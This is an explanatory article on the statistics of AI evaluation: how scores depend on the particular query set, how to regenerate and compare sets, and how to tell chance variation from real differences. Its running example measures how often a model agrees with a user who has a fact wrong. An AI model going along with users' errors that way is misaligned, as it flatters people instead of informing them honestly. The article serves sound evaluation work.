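# Testing whether an AI evaluation's results depend on the particular set of queries

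## What a score on one query set says about other queries

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, today most often a large language model (LLM), a program that answers text with text. The evaluator gives the model a limited number of inputs, called queries, marks each reply, and reports the share that were correct or showed some behaviour of interest. A query can be an exam question, a request of the kind users send, or the opening of a simulated scenario in which the model has to act. A benchmark is a published collection of queries for comparing models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as the model's capabilities, so a good score on a collection of mathematics problems becomes a claim about mathematical reasoning.

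Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model agrees with a user who has got a fact wrong. She writes a description of the test, uses a program to generate 100 queries from it, and finds the unwanted agreement in 19 replies. A colleague runs the same program on the same description, tests the same model on the 100 new queries, and finds it in 28. The second set may happen to contain more queries that trigger the behaviour. The model's replies are partly random, so a second run on the first set might also have given a different count. The program may have written more insistent users the second time, or whoever marked the replies may have been stricter. With 100 queries, the usual 95% margin of error on a rate near 20% is about eight percentage points either way, so chance could plausibly explain the difference, but it takes a statistical test to tell whether the sets differ by more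 than chance allows.

Five terms help distinguish these explanations. A query set is the 100 queries behind one score. The target population is all the queries the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, which here means every message in which a user gets a fact wrong and the model could go along with it. Nobody can list these messages, let alone run them all. The specification is the written description a query set is built from. It covers the property under test, the topics and their shares, the format and the difficulty. The generator turns the specification into queries, and may be a program, a collection of templates, a language model or a group of human writers. A regenerated set, such as the colleague's 100 queries, is the result of running the generator again on the same specification.

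Evaluators often leave the target population unstated. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim of benchmarking as finding out how well a model should perform on tasks similar to those in the dataset. The target population then depends on what counts as "similar", which the specification should define.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

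*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology report NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two readings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to a rate of unwanted behaviour.

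A little algebra shows why the two need different margins of error. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given query correctly, averaged over its own randomness. Benchmark accuracy is the mean of p over the n queries in the set, and generalized accuracy is the mean of p over the whole target population. The evaluator runs each query K times and takes the average of all the results. As an estimate of benchmark accuracy, that average has only one source of error, the model's inconsistency, and its variance is

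mean of p(1 − p) / (n × K).

As an estimate of generalized accuracy it has a further source, because another draw of n queries would have contained easier or harder ones. The variance becomes

variance of p between queries / n + mean of p(1 − p) / (n × K).

The added term cannot be negative, so the interval for generalized accuracy is at least as wide as the interval for benchmark accuracy, and in practice wider. The added term also does not depend on K, so repeated runs of the same queries can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy arbitrarily precise without removing the uncertainty about other queries.

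At one extreme is a model that shows an unwanted behaviour every time on a fifth of the target population of queries and never on the rest. A set of 100 queries will return the same score on every run, so the score looks perfectly precise, but its standard error as an estimate for the population is four percentage points however many times the queries are run. At the other extreme is a model that shows the behaviour with probability 0.2 on every query. Its score varies between runs, and ten runs per query reduce the standard error from four points to about 1.3. Running each query only once cannot distinguish the two models.

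Keller and colleagues tested 22 LLMs on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the results on this set can show which model did better on these particular questions, but not which is better at questions of this kind. According to the same summary, the familiar formula, standard deviation over the square root of n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy with more runs per question, or with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw and gives more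 precision but requires more assumptions.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much that score depends on the choice of questions. NIST compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both. The models answered each table problem more consistently from run to run, and the table problems varied more in difficulty. By the formula above, a new set of table problems should therefore change the score more than an equally large new set of logic problems, if the evaluator runs each question several times.

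### Older versions of the problem

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In 1973 Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", building on a thought experiment that Coleman had published in 1964. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment, in which people handle English nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter draws a random list of nouns and a random list of verbs, tests many people on them, and finds nouns easier by a statistically significant amount. Another draws different lists and finds verbs easier, also significantly. Each result would hold up with new participants, as long as the lists stayed the same. But both experimenters treated a sample of words as fixed, so their results apply to the words they tested and are little evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

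Adding participants does not show whether a result would hold for items that were not tested. *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) raises this objection to a study that emailed more than 250,000 people but used only 10 sender names, each associated with a Black or a White identity. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that common significance tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. In an AI evaluation, repeated runs correspond to the email recipients and queries to the names, so repeating runs on one query set does not show whether the result would hold for other queries.

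Ball and colleagues then demonstrated the fallacy with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They asked it how often one word occurs in a random list made up of two words, using 500 new lists for each version of the task. On lists of 20 words, it was right 48.2% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". With "mango" and "peach" again, putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 76.2%. The textbook margin of error on the 48.2% is about 4.4 points, which covers only chance variation in which lists were drawn. Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is a lower bound on the uncertainty, because the formula leaves out variation from wording and word choice. Newer models may well count better, but the argument about the margin does not depend on that.

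Researchers in educational and psychological testing study this question as parallel-forms reliability. A testing body prepares two versions of a test from the same content plan, and a person should get the same result on either. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, which covers school assessments in the United States for 2025–26, says that students of equal ability should get equal results whichever items they take. Classical test theory defines reliability as the correlation between scores on a test and a parallel one, although *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length* notes that truly parallel tests are nearly impossible to obtain.

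Comparing the average scores on two versions of a test can lead to a different conclusion than correlating the scores. In *Development and Validation of a Rapid Tool to Measure Pragmatic Abilities*, 79 people took two forms of a short test of how well they use language in context. The averages were 0.83 and 0.84, but the correlation between the forms was a moderate 0.48, so people who did well on one form often did less well on the other. Two versions can also correlate highly while one gives systematically lower scores, as *Interformat Reliability of Digital Psychiatric Self-Report Questionnaires* warns. Similarly, two query sets might produce the same average score across models but a different top model, or the same ranking but different rates of misbehavior for every model.

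### Where the variation comes from

A change of query set is only one of the things that can move a score. At least five need separating.

- The model's random answers. Most LLMs pick each word partly by lot, so the same query can get a different reply. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traced about 11% of the variance in originality to this source, and about 34% of the variance in fluency.
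- The wording. The same question can come in another phrasing or layout. The effect was enormous in the counting task above and small in other tests.
- The choice of queries. Some members of the target population are harder than others, or more likely to trigger the behaviour, and each set contains its own selection.
- The generator. Two programs, or two language models, can work from one specification and still favour different topics, lengths or levels of difficulty.
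- The judge, meaning whoever or whatever marks the replies. In many evaluations this is another LLM, with randomness and standards of its own.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured several of these shares by varying queries, wordings and judges together. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and wording made up under 3%. On items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which LLM judges decide whether a reply is unsafe, the judges and their disagreements over particular items and wordings accounted for 73% of the variance. Messing's model has no term for the generator.

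Judges differ by more than their random noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on the same material and compared three judges. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread within one judge, and one judge scored faithfulness 0.075 higher on average than another, with both averages between 0.8 and 0.9. Noise within a judge can still be large, and it made up 44.7% of the variance in single scores in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). An evaluator who changes the judge along with the query set therefore cannot attribute the difference in scores to the queries.

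### Random spread and dataset bias

More queries cure some of this variation and not the rest. Without its interaction terms, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is roughly

query variance / N + wording variance / V + judge variance / M + answer variance / (N × V × M × R),

for N queries, V wordings, M judges and R repeated runs. Each source shrinks only when the evaluator takes more draws of that source. A thousand extra queries do nothing to the judge term if there is still one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a striking case from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. Differences between scenarios were the largest source of variance in any single mark, but averaging over many scenarios wore them down, and the judge's offset was left with more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score at the default setting.

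The variance between generators would enter the formula in the same way, divided by the number of generators, which is usually one. Suppose scores on single queries have a standard deviation of 0.4, and average scores for different generators have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is then 6.4 percentage points with 100 queries from one generator, and still 5.0 with 10,000.

Within a single evaluation, that remaining error is dataset bias, a systematic difference between the query set and the target population that shifts the score. Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour on half of the queries in which the user is insistent and on a tenth of the others. Insistent users make up a quarter of the target population, so the true rate is 20%. If the generator makes half of its users insistent, its query sets will give an average rate of 30%. At 100 queries, the margin of error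 is about nine points, so an interval centred on 30% just misses the true rate. Increasing the set to 10,000 queries cuts the margin to under one point but leaves the estimate at 30%, and the narrow interval makes the error harder to suspect. Messing's simulations show the same pattern for wording and judges. Intervals that ignore these sources of error miss the true value more often as the number of items grows.

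Even a large query set can differ systematically from the queries it is compared with. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and making 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the whole numbers in the 5,000 variants are systematically larger than those in the originals. The share of numbers at or below a given size differs between the two sets by as much as 12 percentage points. Models tend to do worse at arithmetic with longer numbers, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the larger numbers rather than the novelty of the questions. Making 500 variants per question with the same procedure would not have removed this shift.

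A specification guards against such shifts only for the features it controls, and only if it describes them in a way that fits the model. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a regenerated set with a larger share of chemistry would probably lower their scores. Specifying each topic's share would prevent that. Difficulty is harder to control because the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Two sets with matching labels could therefore still differ in difficulty.

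Comparing scores across query sets reveals the effect of a generator's habits only if different generators built the sets. If ten generators each build a set, their habits show up as differences between the ten scores. A single generator would put the same habits in all ten sets, so the scores could all be close to the same wrong value.

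## Deciding what to redraw and what to hold fixed

A comparison between query sets cancels whatever the sets have in common. Write the score on set j as

score j = true rate + c + d_j + e_j,

where c is the combined shift from everything the sets share, such as the generator, the specification and the judge. The term d_j is the shift from whatever the evaluator redrew for set j, and e_j comes from the model's random answers. The difference between sets 1 and 2 is then (d_1 − d_2) + (e_1 − e_2), and c has dropped out. It could be one point or twenty, and the scores would lie exactly as close together. More sets of the same kind give a better estimate of how much d varies, but no information about c. Varying the generator between sets moves its effect from c into d.

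An evaluator can redraw a test at six levels, from a simple rerun to a test by someone else.

| What the evaluator redraws | What agreement would show | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to the same queries | The score does not depend on a lucky run | The wording, choice and source of the queries |
| Paraphrases of the same queries | The average does not depend on the exact wording | Whether other questions would give the same score |
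| New names, numbers or details in the same templates | The score does not depend on those particular values | Whether the templates represent the target population |
| New templates or scenarios from the same generator | The score holds for what this generator tends to produce from this specification | The generator's habits and any error in the specification |
| A new generator with the same specification | The score does not depend on one generator's habits | Habits that the generators share, and the specification |
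| A new source or author | The score holds across separate ideas of what the test should contain | Blind spots common to all the sources, and the judge if it stays the same |

A change at one level of the table usually brings changes at the levels above it, since a new template also has new wording and new values. Agreement after a change further down the table therefore shows that the result holds across more kinds of change, but disagreement there is harder to trace to a cause. The right level depends on the claim. A rerun is enough to check that a model still performs as before on a fixed test after a move to other servers. A claim about how a model treats users in general needs at least new scenarios, and preferably a second generator or author.

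### Reruns and paraphrases

Rerunning the same queries is the easiest check. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic language models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark, with the prompts, settings and judge models held fixed and only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark was a test of long documents with 100 questions, where the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. On a test of Arab culture with 180 questions, it averaged 1.3 points. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error for a fresh draw of 180 questions would be about 3.2 points, more than twice the standard deviation between runs.

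In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of AI agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 tasks five times and got the same score every time on 48 of them. The average was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Because this model's score on almost every task stays the same between runs, its average depends mainly on which 50 tasks are in the set. The standard error from drawing a different 50 could be as high as four points.

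Some evaluators state this limit. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point over three runs. It warns against using them to judge whether two models differ, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items, which it calls the dominant source. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a generator of test questions for AI systems that search a company's documents. They ran each search agent three times, and the standard deviation of the average score was between 0.002 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that these repeats do not measure the variability from regenerating the questions or choosing new documents.

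Paraphrases change the wording but not the question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They then assembled 1,000 versions of each test, choosing the original or one of its paraphrases at random for every question, and scored 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on most of the reworded versions, five did about as well and one did worse. The order of the models hardly changed, with Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orderings) above 0.9 on every benchmark. Even so, the average model's answer changed with the wording on between 15% and 30% of the questions.

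Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a similar contrast on questions with free-text answers. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, rewording typically changed average accuracy by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3, but up to 47% of the questions got conflicting results across wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, had the same accuracy on the benchmark TruthfulQA whether they scored its answer to the original wording or used its most frequent result across wordings, even though those two results differed for 23% of the questions.

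Independent changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving the average steady. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 questions, the wording determines whether the answer is right, with even odds each way. The scores of reworded sets would then have a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

Rewording can also shift all the scores in one direction, so the changes don't cancel out. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. The models may have been trained on the original questions, as Lunardi and colleagues suspect for older benchmarks. Some paraphrases may also have lost a detail needed for the answer. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning on 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined, so a few faulty paraphrases probably got through. An evaluator who compared the paraphrased sets only with each other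 would not notice the shift, because every set contains it.

Paraphrasing questions reveals more variation than rerunning them. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions in seven wordings, with five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. But paraphrasing doesn't change which questions are asked. Messing found that on MMLU the choice of questions matters far more than their wording, so most of the uncertainty there remains after any amount of paraphrasing.

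### New queries, new generators and new authors

A program that writes queries can produce a new set for each seed, for example by putting new names and numbers into mathematics templates. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports the accuracy of eight models on 20 independently seeded draws. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between models and test conditions that persist across draws, was 0.949. This is strong evidence that the choice of draw matters little within this program, at least at the easy setting used for the check. All 20 draws followed the same construction rules, so their agreement is not evidence about kinds of exception that the program never writes.

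Using a different language model to generate the queries may change them less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the replies of more than 70 language models to open-ended questions. Individual models often repeated themselves, and different models wrote similar replies, sometimes sharing whole phrases. Two models given the same specification could therefore favour the same topics and plots. Queries written by people for the test, or taken from real user messages, are a more independent comparison.

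Sharma and colleagues compared generated and human-written questions about the same two document collections. On RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents, the best of nine search systems scored 0.75 on the human questions and 0.47 on the generated ones, a gap more than ten times the largest standard deviation between repeated runs. On TechQA, a collection of IBM support notes, the best score was lower on the human questions (0.47) than on the generated ones (0.52). The order of the systems also changed. In one of the two agent set-ups, the smallest of three Claude models came first on the human TechQA questions and last on the generated ones.

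The generated and human questions also differed in how many documents they required. Of the 100 generated RepLiQA questions in this comparison, 72 required more than one document, while each human question relied on a single document. A shared specification would have held the number of documents fixed and made the effect of the author easier to see.

### Generating the sets step by step

1. Write the specification first, with a share for each topic and each level of difficulty, and give every set the same quotas. Sharma and colleagues turn shares into whole numbers with a method that legislatures have used to allot seats. Each category gets the whole part of its quota, and the leftover places go to the largest fractions. With 80 queries and shares of 48%, 31% and 21%, the exact quotas are 38.4, 24.8 and 16.8, so the categories get 38, 25 and 17. Separate quotas for topic and difficulty still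 allow one set to have its hard queries in chemistry and another in law. Quotas for each combination prevent this if the sets are large enough. Difficulty should refer to something the generator can control, such as the number of reasoning steps, since writers' labels were a poor guide in NIST's data.

2. Generate each set in a fresh run with its own seed, and record the seed, the generator's version and its instructions. If the generator is a language model, each set also needs a new conversation, so that the queries of one set do not steer the next. The model must sample its words with some randomness, or a new seed will return nearly the same set.

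3. Remove duplicates within each set and across sets. In both of their studies, Faghih and colleagues counted the words that two texts share, divided by the length of the shorter text, and discarded paraphrases that scored above 0.8 against the original. This catches near-copies but misses the same question in different words. It would also flag two instances of one template, which belong in the test if the evaluator means to redraw only the values. When two sets contain the same query, the evaluator should choose at random which one loses it and refill that set from its own run. Always deleting from the later set would leave it with the more unusual queries.

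4. Check validity and answer keys before any model under test has answered, by the same rules for every set. For *Jais 3*, three language models audited 15 existing benchmark sets, and the team removed the 5.3% of items that all three had flagged. One answer key gave NATO 15 members, although it now has 32. The checker should not be the writer. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues used one model to write paraphrases and two others to check them. Looking at scores first is dangerous because people search harder for faults in a set that disagrees with the rest, and by removing what they find they can create the agreement they wanted to test. Even a blind check can add a bias to all the sets. A checker that rejects every question it cannot solve will make them all too easy.

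5. Freeze the sets. Save the exact text, the answer keys and the marking instructions, and apply any later correction to all sets under the same rule, followed by a new scoring.

6. Score every set with the same model version, sampling settings, tools, time limits and judge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model again by the same recipe with only the random seed changed. The resulting variation in scores was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 items. A silent model update between two sets could thus look like an effect of the queries. Rules for failed runs need fixing too. In one of the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, the score of Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.40 if they left out failed runs and 0.35 if they counted them as zero.

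### Queries that appear in more than one set

Duplicates across sets make the scores agree for a trivial reason. Take two sets of n queries with a fraction f in common, and let σ² be the variance of the scores on single queries. If the model answers each query the same way every time, the shared queries add the same amount to both totals and cancel in the difference. Only n(1 − f) queries in each set can make the scores differ, so the variance of the difference is

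2σ²(1 − f) / n

rather than 2σ²/n. The same factor applies to the expected variance among several sets if every pair shares a fraction f. With 100 queries per set and σ = 0.4, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.7 points without overlap and 4.0 points if half the queries are shared. An evaluator who knows only the first figure will think the sets agree unusually well, and may miss a real difference between the unshared halves. The factor is approximate because a model with random answers can respond differently to a shared query the second time. That part of the variance does not shrink.

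Language models produce such overlap without anyone intending it. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes repeatedly asking a model for five exam questions without showing it its earlier questions. After 200 batches, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. If near-duplicates behaved like exact copies, two sets with that much overlap would differ by about 19% less than the usual formula predicts.

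Duplicate queries within a set can make chance differences between sets look real. If a set of 100 queries contains each query twice, it has only 50 different queries, so the choice of queries contributes twice as much variance as the evaluator expects from 100.

### Splitting one large pool

An easier way to get several sets is to generate one large pool, shuffle it and cut it into parts, such as 1,000 queries into ten parts of 100. Because the cut is random, the parts' scores differ only because of which queries each part contains and the randomness in the model's answers. The spread of these scores therefore directly estimates how much a score on 100 queries varies by chance. Shuffling within each topic and level of difficulty is best, so that every part meets the quotas.

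All the parts share the pool's biases. If they are equal in size, their average score equals the pool's score however the evaluator shuffles the items, so no split can show whether that score is too high or too low. With the earlier generator that wrote too many insistent users, the parts' scores would scatter around 30%, with no sign that the true rate is 20%. Bootstrap intervals have the same limit because they come from repeatedly resampling the same items. Sharma and colleagues say that their intervals do not cover regenerated questions or new document collections.

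Comparing regenerated sets can show whether runs of the generator differ, and splitting each set shows how much difference to expect from chance. An evaluator might generate five sets of 400 queries in separate runs and randomly split each into four parts of 100. If the runs differ only by chance, their average scores should have half the standard deviation of the parts' averages, because each run has four times as many queries. A clearly larger spread between runs means that something else changed, perhaps the mix of topics or the tone of the users. If the spread is no larger than chance predicts, more runs of the same generator will add little, and the money is better spent on a second generator or on human writers.

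## Telling chance variation from real differences between sets

Scores vary between query sets by chance because each set is a finite random draw. An evaluator can measure this chance spread by splitting one pool of queries into random parts and comparing their scores. If the queries are independent, a formula gives the same quantity without extra queries, and the evaluator can compare it with the spread of scores across the regenerated sets. Only variation beyond the chance spread needs another explanation.

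### The size of the chance spread

Suppose every set contains n independent queries, the model answers each query once, and a reply counts as 1 if it shows the behaviour (a hit) and as 0 if it does not. Query i has its own hit probability p_i, and p is the average of these probabilities over everything the generator could write. The choice of query and the model's random answers contribute these variances to a single result:

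between queries: mean of p_i² − p²

within queries: mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = p − mean of p_i².

When they are added, the mean of p_i² cancels and leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p). A set's score is the average of n such results, so its variance is

p(1 − p) / n.

The formula does not depend on how much of the variance comes from each source. If two models have the same overall rate, the chance spread between sets is the same even if one always reacts the same way to a given query and the other reacts at random. At a rate of 30% and 100 queries per set, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points for both.

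Repeated answers to each query reduce only the variance within queries, as in the earlier formula for generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the hit probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 between queries and 1/6 within them. Two answers per query then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills with 1,000 tasks and three runs per task, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance, so more runs could have removed at most the remaining 8% to 15%.

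Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to get rid of the variance within queries. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread probabilities, a temperature of zero turns every p_i above one half into 1 and every p_i below it into 0, which triples the variance between queries from 1/12 to 1/4. The chance spread with one answer per query stays the same, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the rate itself.

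Evaluators who collect several answers to each query sometimes count each answer as a separate query, which Miller also warns against. Suppose there are five sets of 200 queries, and the model gets the same result every time it sees a given query. Collecting five answers per query gives 1,000 results per set, which contain no more information than 200. If each result is counted as a separate query, the variance expected from chance is a fifth of what it should be, and a test at the 5% level would report a difference between sets about 75% of the time when there is none.

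Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation from the model's answers prediction noise. Wang finds that prediction noise is typically larger when two models are compared on the same questions, where much of the effect of hard and easy questions cancels. This need not contradict the figures from *L2-Bench*, because that effect does not cancel when one model answers two different sets.

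Evaluators often report the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which grows with the number of sets even if the scores differ only by chance. Engineers have long used tables of the expected gap to monitor production lines. According to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations for two draws from a normal distribution, 1.69 for three and 2.33 for five. With 100 queries per set and a rate of 30%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 8 points among three sets and 11 among five, so a 10-point gap among five sets is unremarkable.

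### Testing five sets for a common rate

Suppose the evaluator from the first example, who studies how often a model agrees with a mistaken user, generates five sets of 200 queries. The model answers each query once, and the sets give 40, 46, 38, 62 and 44 hits, or rates of 20%, 23%, 19%, 31% and 22%. The pooled rate is 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. If all five sets had the same true rate, we would expect about 46 hits in each.

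The chi-squared test compares the actual deviations from 46 with those that chance would produce. It squares each deviation, adds the squares and divides by the variance of a single count:

χ² = sum of (hits − np)² / (np(1 − p)).

The deviations are −6, 0, −8, 16 and −2, and their squares add up to 360. The variance of a count is 200 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35.4, so χ² is 360 / 35.4, or 10.2. If the true rates were equal, χ² would average 4. This average is the degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of sets because the evaluator estimated the common rate from the same data. Chance alone would give a χ² of 10.2 or more about 4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.04.

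The p-value does not measure how much the sets differ. To estimate that, the evaluator can compare the standard deviation of the five rates, 4.7 points, with the 3.0 points expected by chance. Standard deviations cannot be subtracted directly, so the evaluator subtracts their squares, the variances: 22.5 − 8.9 = 13.6. The result is the excess variance, the variation beyond what chance is expected to produce. Its square root, about 3.7 points, estimates the standard deviation of the sets' true rates.

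I-squared, a statistic from meta-analysis, expresses the excess as a share of the observed variance. Here it is 13.6 / 22.5, or about 0.61, which also equals (χ² − 4) / χ². I-squared depends on the size of the sets as well as the differences between them, so a value of 0.61 does not mean that the differences are large. With the same excess of 3.7 points, it would be about 0.28 for sets of 50 queries and 0.89 for sets of 1,000, because larger sets have a smaller chance spread. An evaluator who wants to know how much a score could change with a new set should look at the excess in points.

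A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence that the sets really differ. If the fourth set had 61 hits instead of 62, the p-value would have been 0.054, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The result also depends almost entirely on that set. The other four vary less than chance would predict, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points compared with an expected 2.9. Something may have gone wrong in the fourth run, such as a changed instruction to the generator or a cluster of similar queries, and the evaluator can easily check for this.

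Comparing only the two extreme sets would exaggerate the evidence. A test of 62 hits against 38 gives a p-value of about 0.006, but five sets form ten pairs, and the evaluator chose this pair because it had the widest gap.

If an inspection finds no fault, the best next step is to test a new batch of sets, with the number of sets fixed in advance. Adding sets one at a time until the result becomes or stops being significant would invalidate the p-value. A non-significant result in the new batch would not settle the question, because even if the true excess were exactly 3.7 points, five new sets of 200 would give a significant result only about 44% of the time.

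Until then, the margin of error should reflect this doubt. The 95% interval is 23% plus or minus 2.6 points if the evaluator treats all 1,000 queries as one sample, but plus or minus 5.9 points if the five set scores are treated as five observations. The wider interval accounts for differences between runs of the generator, but not for any bias that all the runs share.

### What a few sets show about their own spread

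The standard deviation of five scores is an uncertain estimate. If set scores follow a normal distribution, a formula based on the chi-squared distribution gives its 95% interval. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives the formula for spreadsheets and notes that the interval is lopsided in small samples, extending much further above the estimate than below it.

| Number of sets | Lower limit, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation | Upper limit |
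|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the five sets in the example, the interval runs from 2.8 to 13.6 points. It just includes the 3.0 points expected by chance, even though the chi-squared test was significant, because the test detects only excess spread while the interval allows for error in both directions. At the upper end, the sets' true rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and a score from any one set would be a poor guide to the others.

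Three sets are too few to estimate precisely how much scores vary between sets. If three scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could be as low as 1 point or as high as 12.

A non-significant test is therefore weak evidence of stability. Suppose the true rates of the sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, as large as the chance spread in the example. With five sets of 200 queries, the test will detect the difference in only 32% of comparisons. In 26%, the observed spread will be no larger than chance predicts, so the estimated excess will be zero. Using twenty sets of 200 raises the detection rate to 73%, because the spread can be estimated more precisely. Using five sets of 1,000 raises it to 82%, because each set's observed rate varies less by chance.

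Researchers who study variance itself use more repetitions. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the scores of reasoning systems change between identical runs. It used 30 runs, after calculating that at least nine were needed to detect a variance above its chosen threshold. Shifts between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance in individual results, far less than the differences between questions and the way particular systems handled them. Running the same queries 30 times takes little work, but few evaluators will generate and check 30 new query sets.

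An evaluator who wants to show that sets agree closely enough needs an equivalence test, which requires a tolerance fixed in advance.

### Related queries and fixed quotas

The formula p(1 − p) / n assumes independent queries, but generators often produce queries in related groups. Ten may come from one template, or five may be about the same document. If one query in a group is hard for the model, the others probably are too, so each adds less information than an independent query would.

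Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of queries per group. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between groups. The design effect multiplies the variance of the score. With 20 templates, ten queries from each and ρ = 0.2, it is 2.8, so 200 queries provide as much information as about 71 independent ones.

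Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only 10%. The size of the correction depends on the data, so an evaluator cannot reuse a correction calculated for a different benchmark.

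For regenerated sets, the right correction also depends on what the evaluator redraws. If every set has new templates, differences between templates add to the chance spread. If all the sets use the same templates with new names and numbers, those differences cancel, and the chance spread is smaller than for independent queries.

Quotas also reduce chance variation between sets. Suppose half of each set covers medicine, where the model agrees with mistaken users 6% of the time, and half covers history, where it does so 40% of the time. The overall rate is 23%, and no set can score high just because it contains more history. The five counts from the example therefore support quite different conclusions depending on how the sets were made.

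| How the evaluator built each set of 200 | Chance standard deviation (points) | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent queries | 3.0 | 10.2 | 0.04 |
| Half medicine, half history | 2.7 | 12.1 | 0.02 |
| The same 20 templates in all sets, ten new instances of each | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.01 |
| 20 new templates per set, ten instances of each | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.46 |

The template rows assume ρ = 0.2. With new templates in every set, the observed spread of 4.7 points is slightly less than expected by chance. An evaluator who used the simple formula would have looked for a fault in the fourth set, even though its high score was due to chance in the selection of its 20 templates.

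Estimating ρ requires many groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer groups. A single set has only 20 templates, so the evaluator should estimate ρ from all 100 together.

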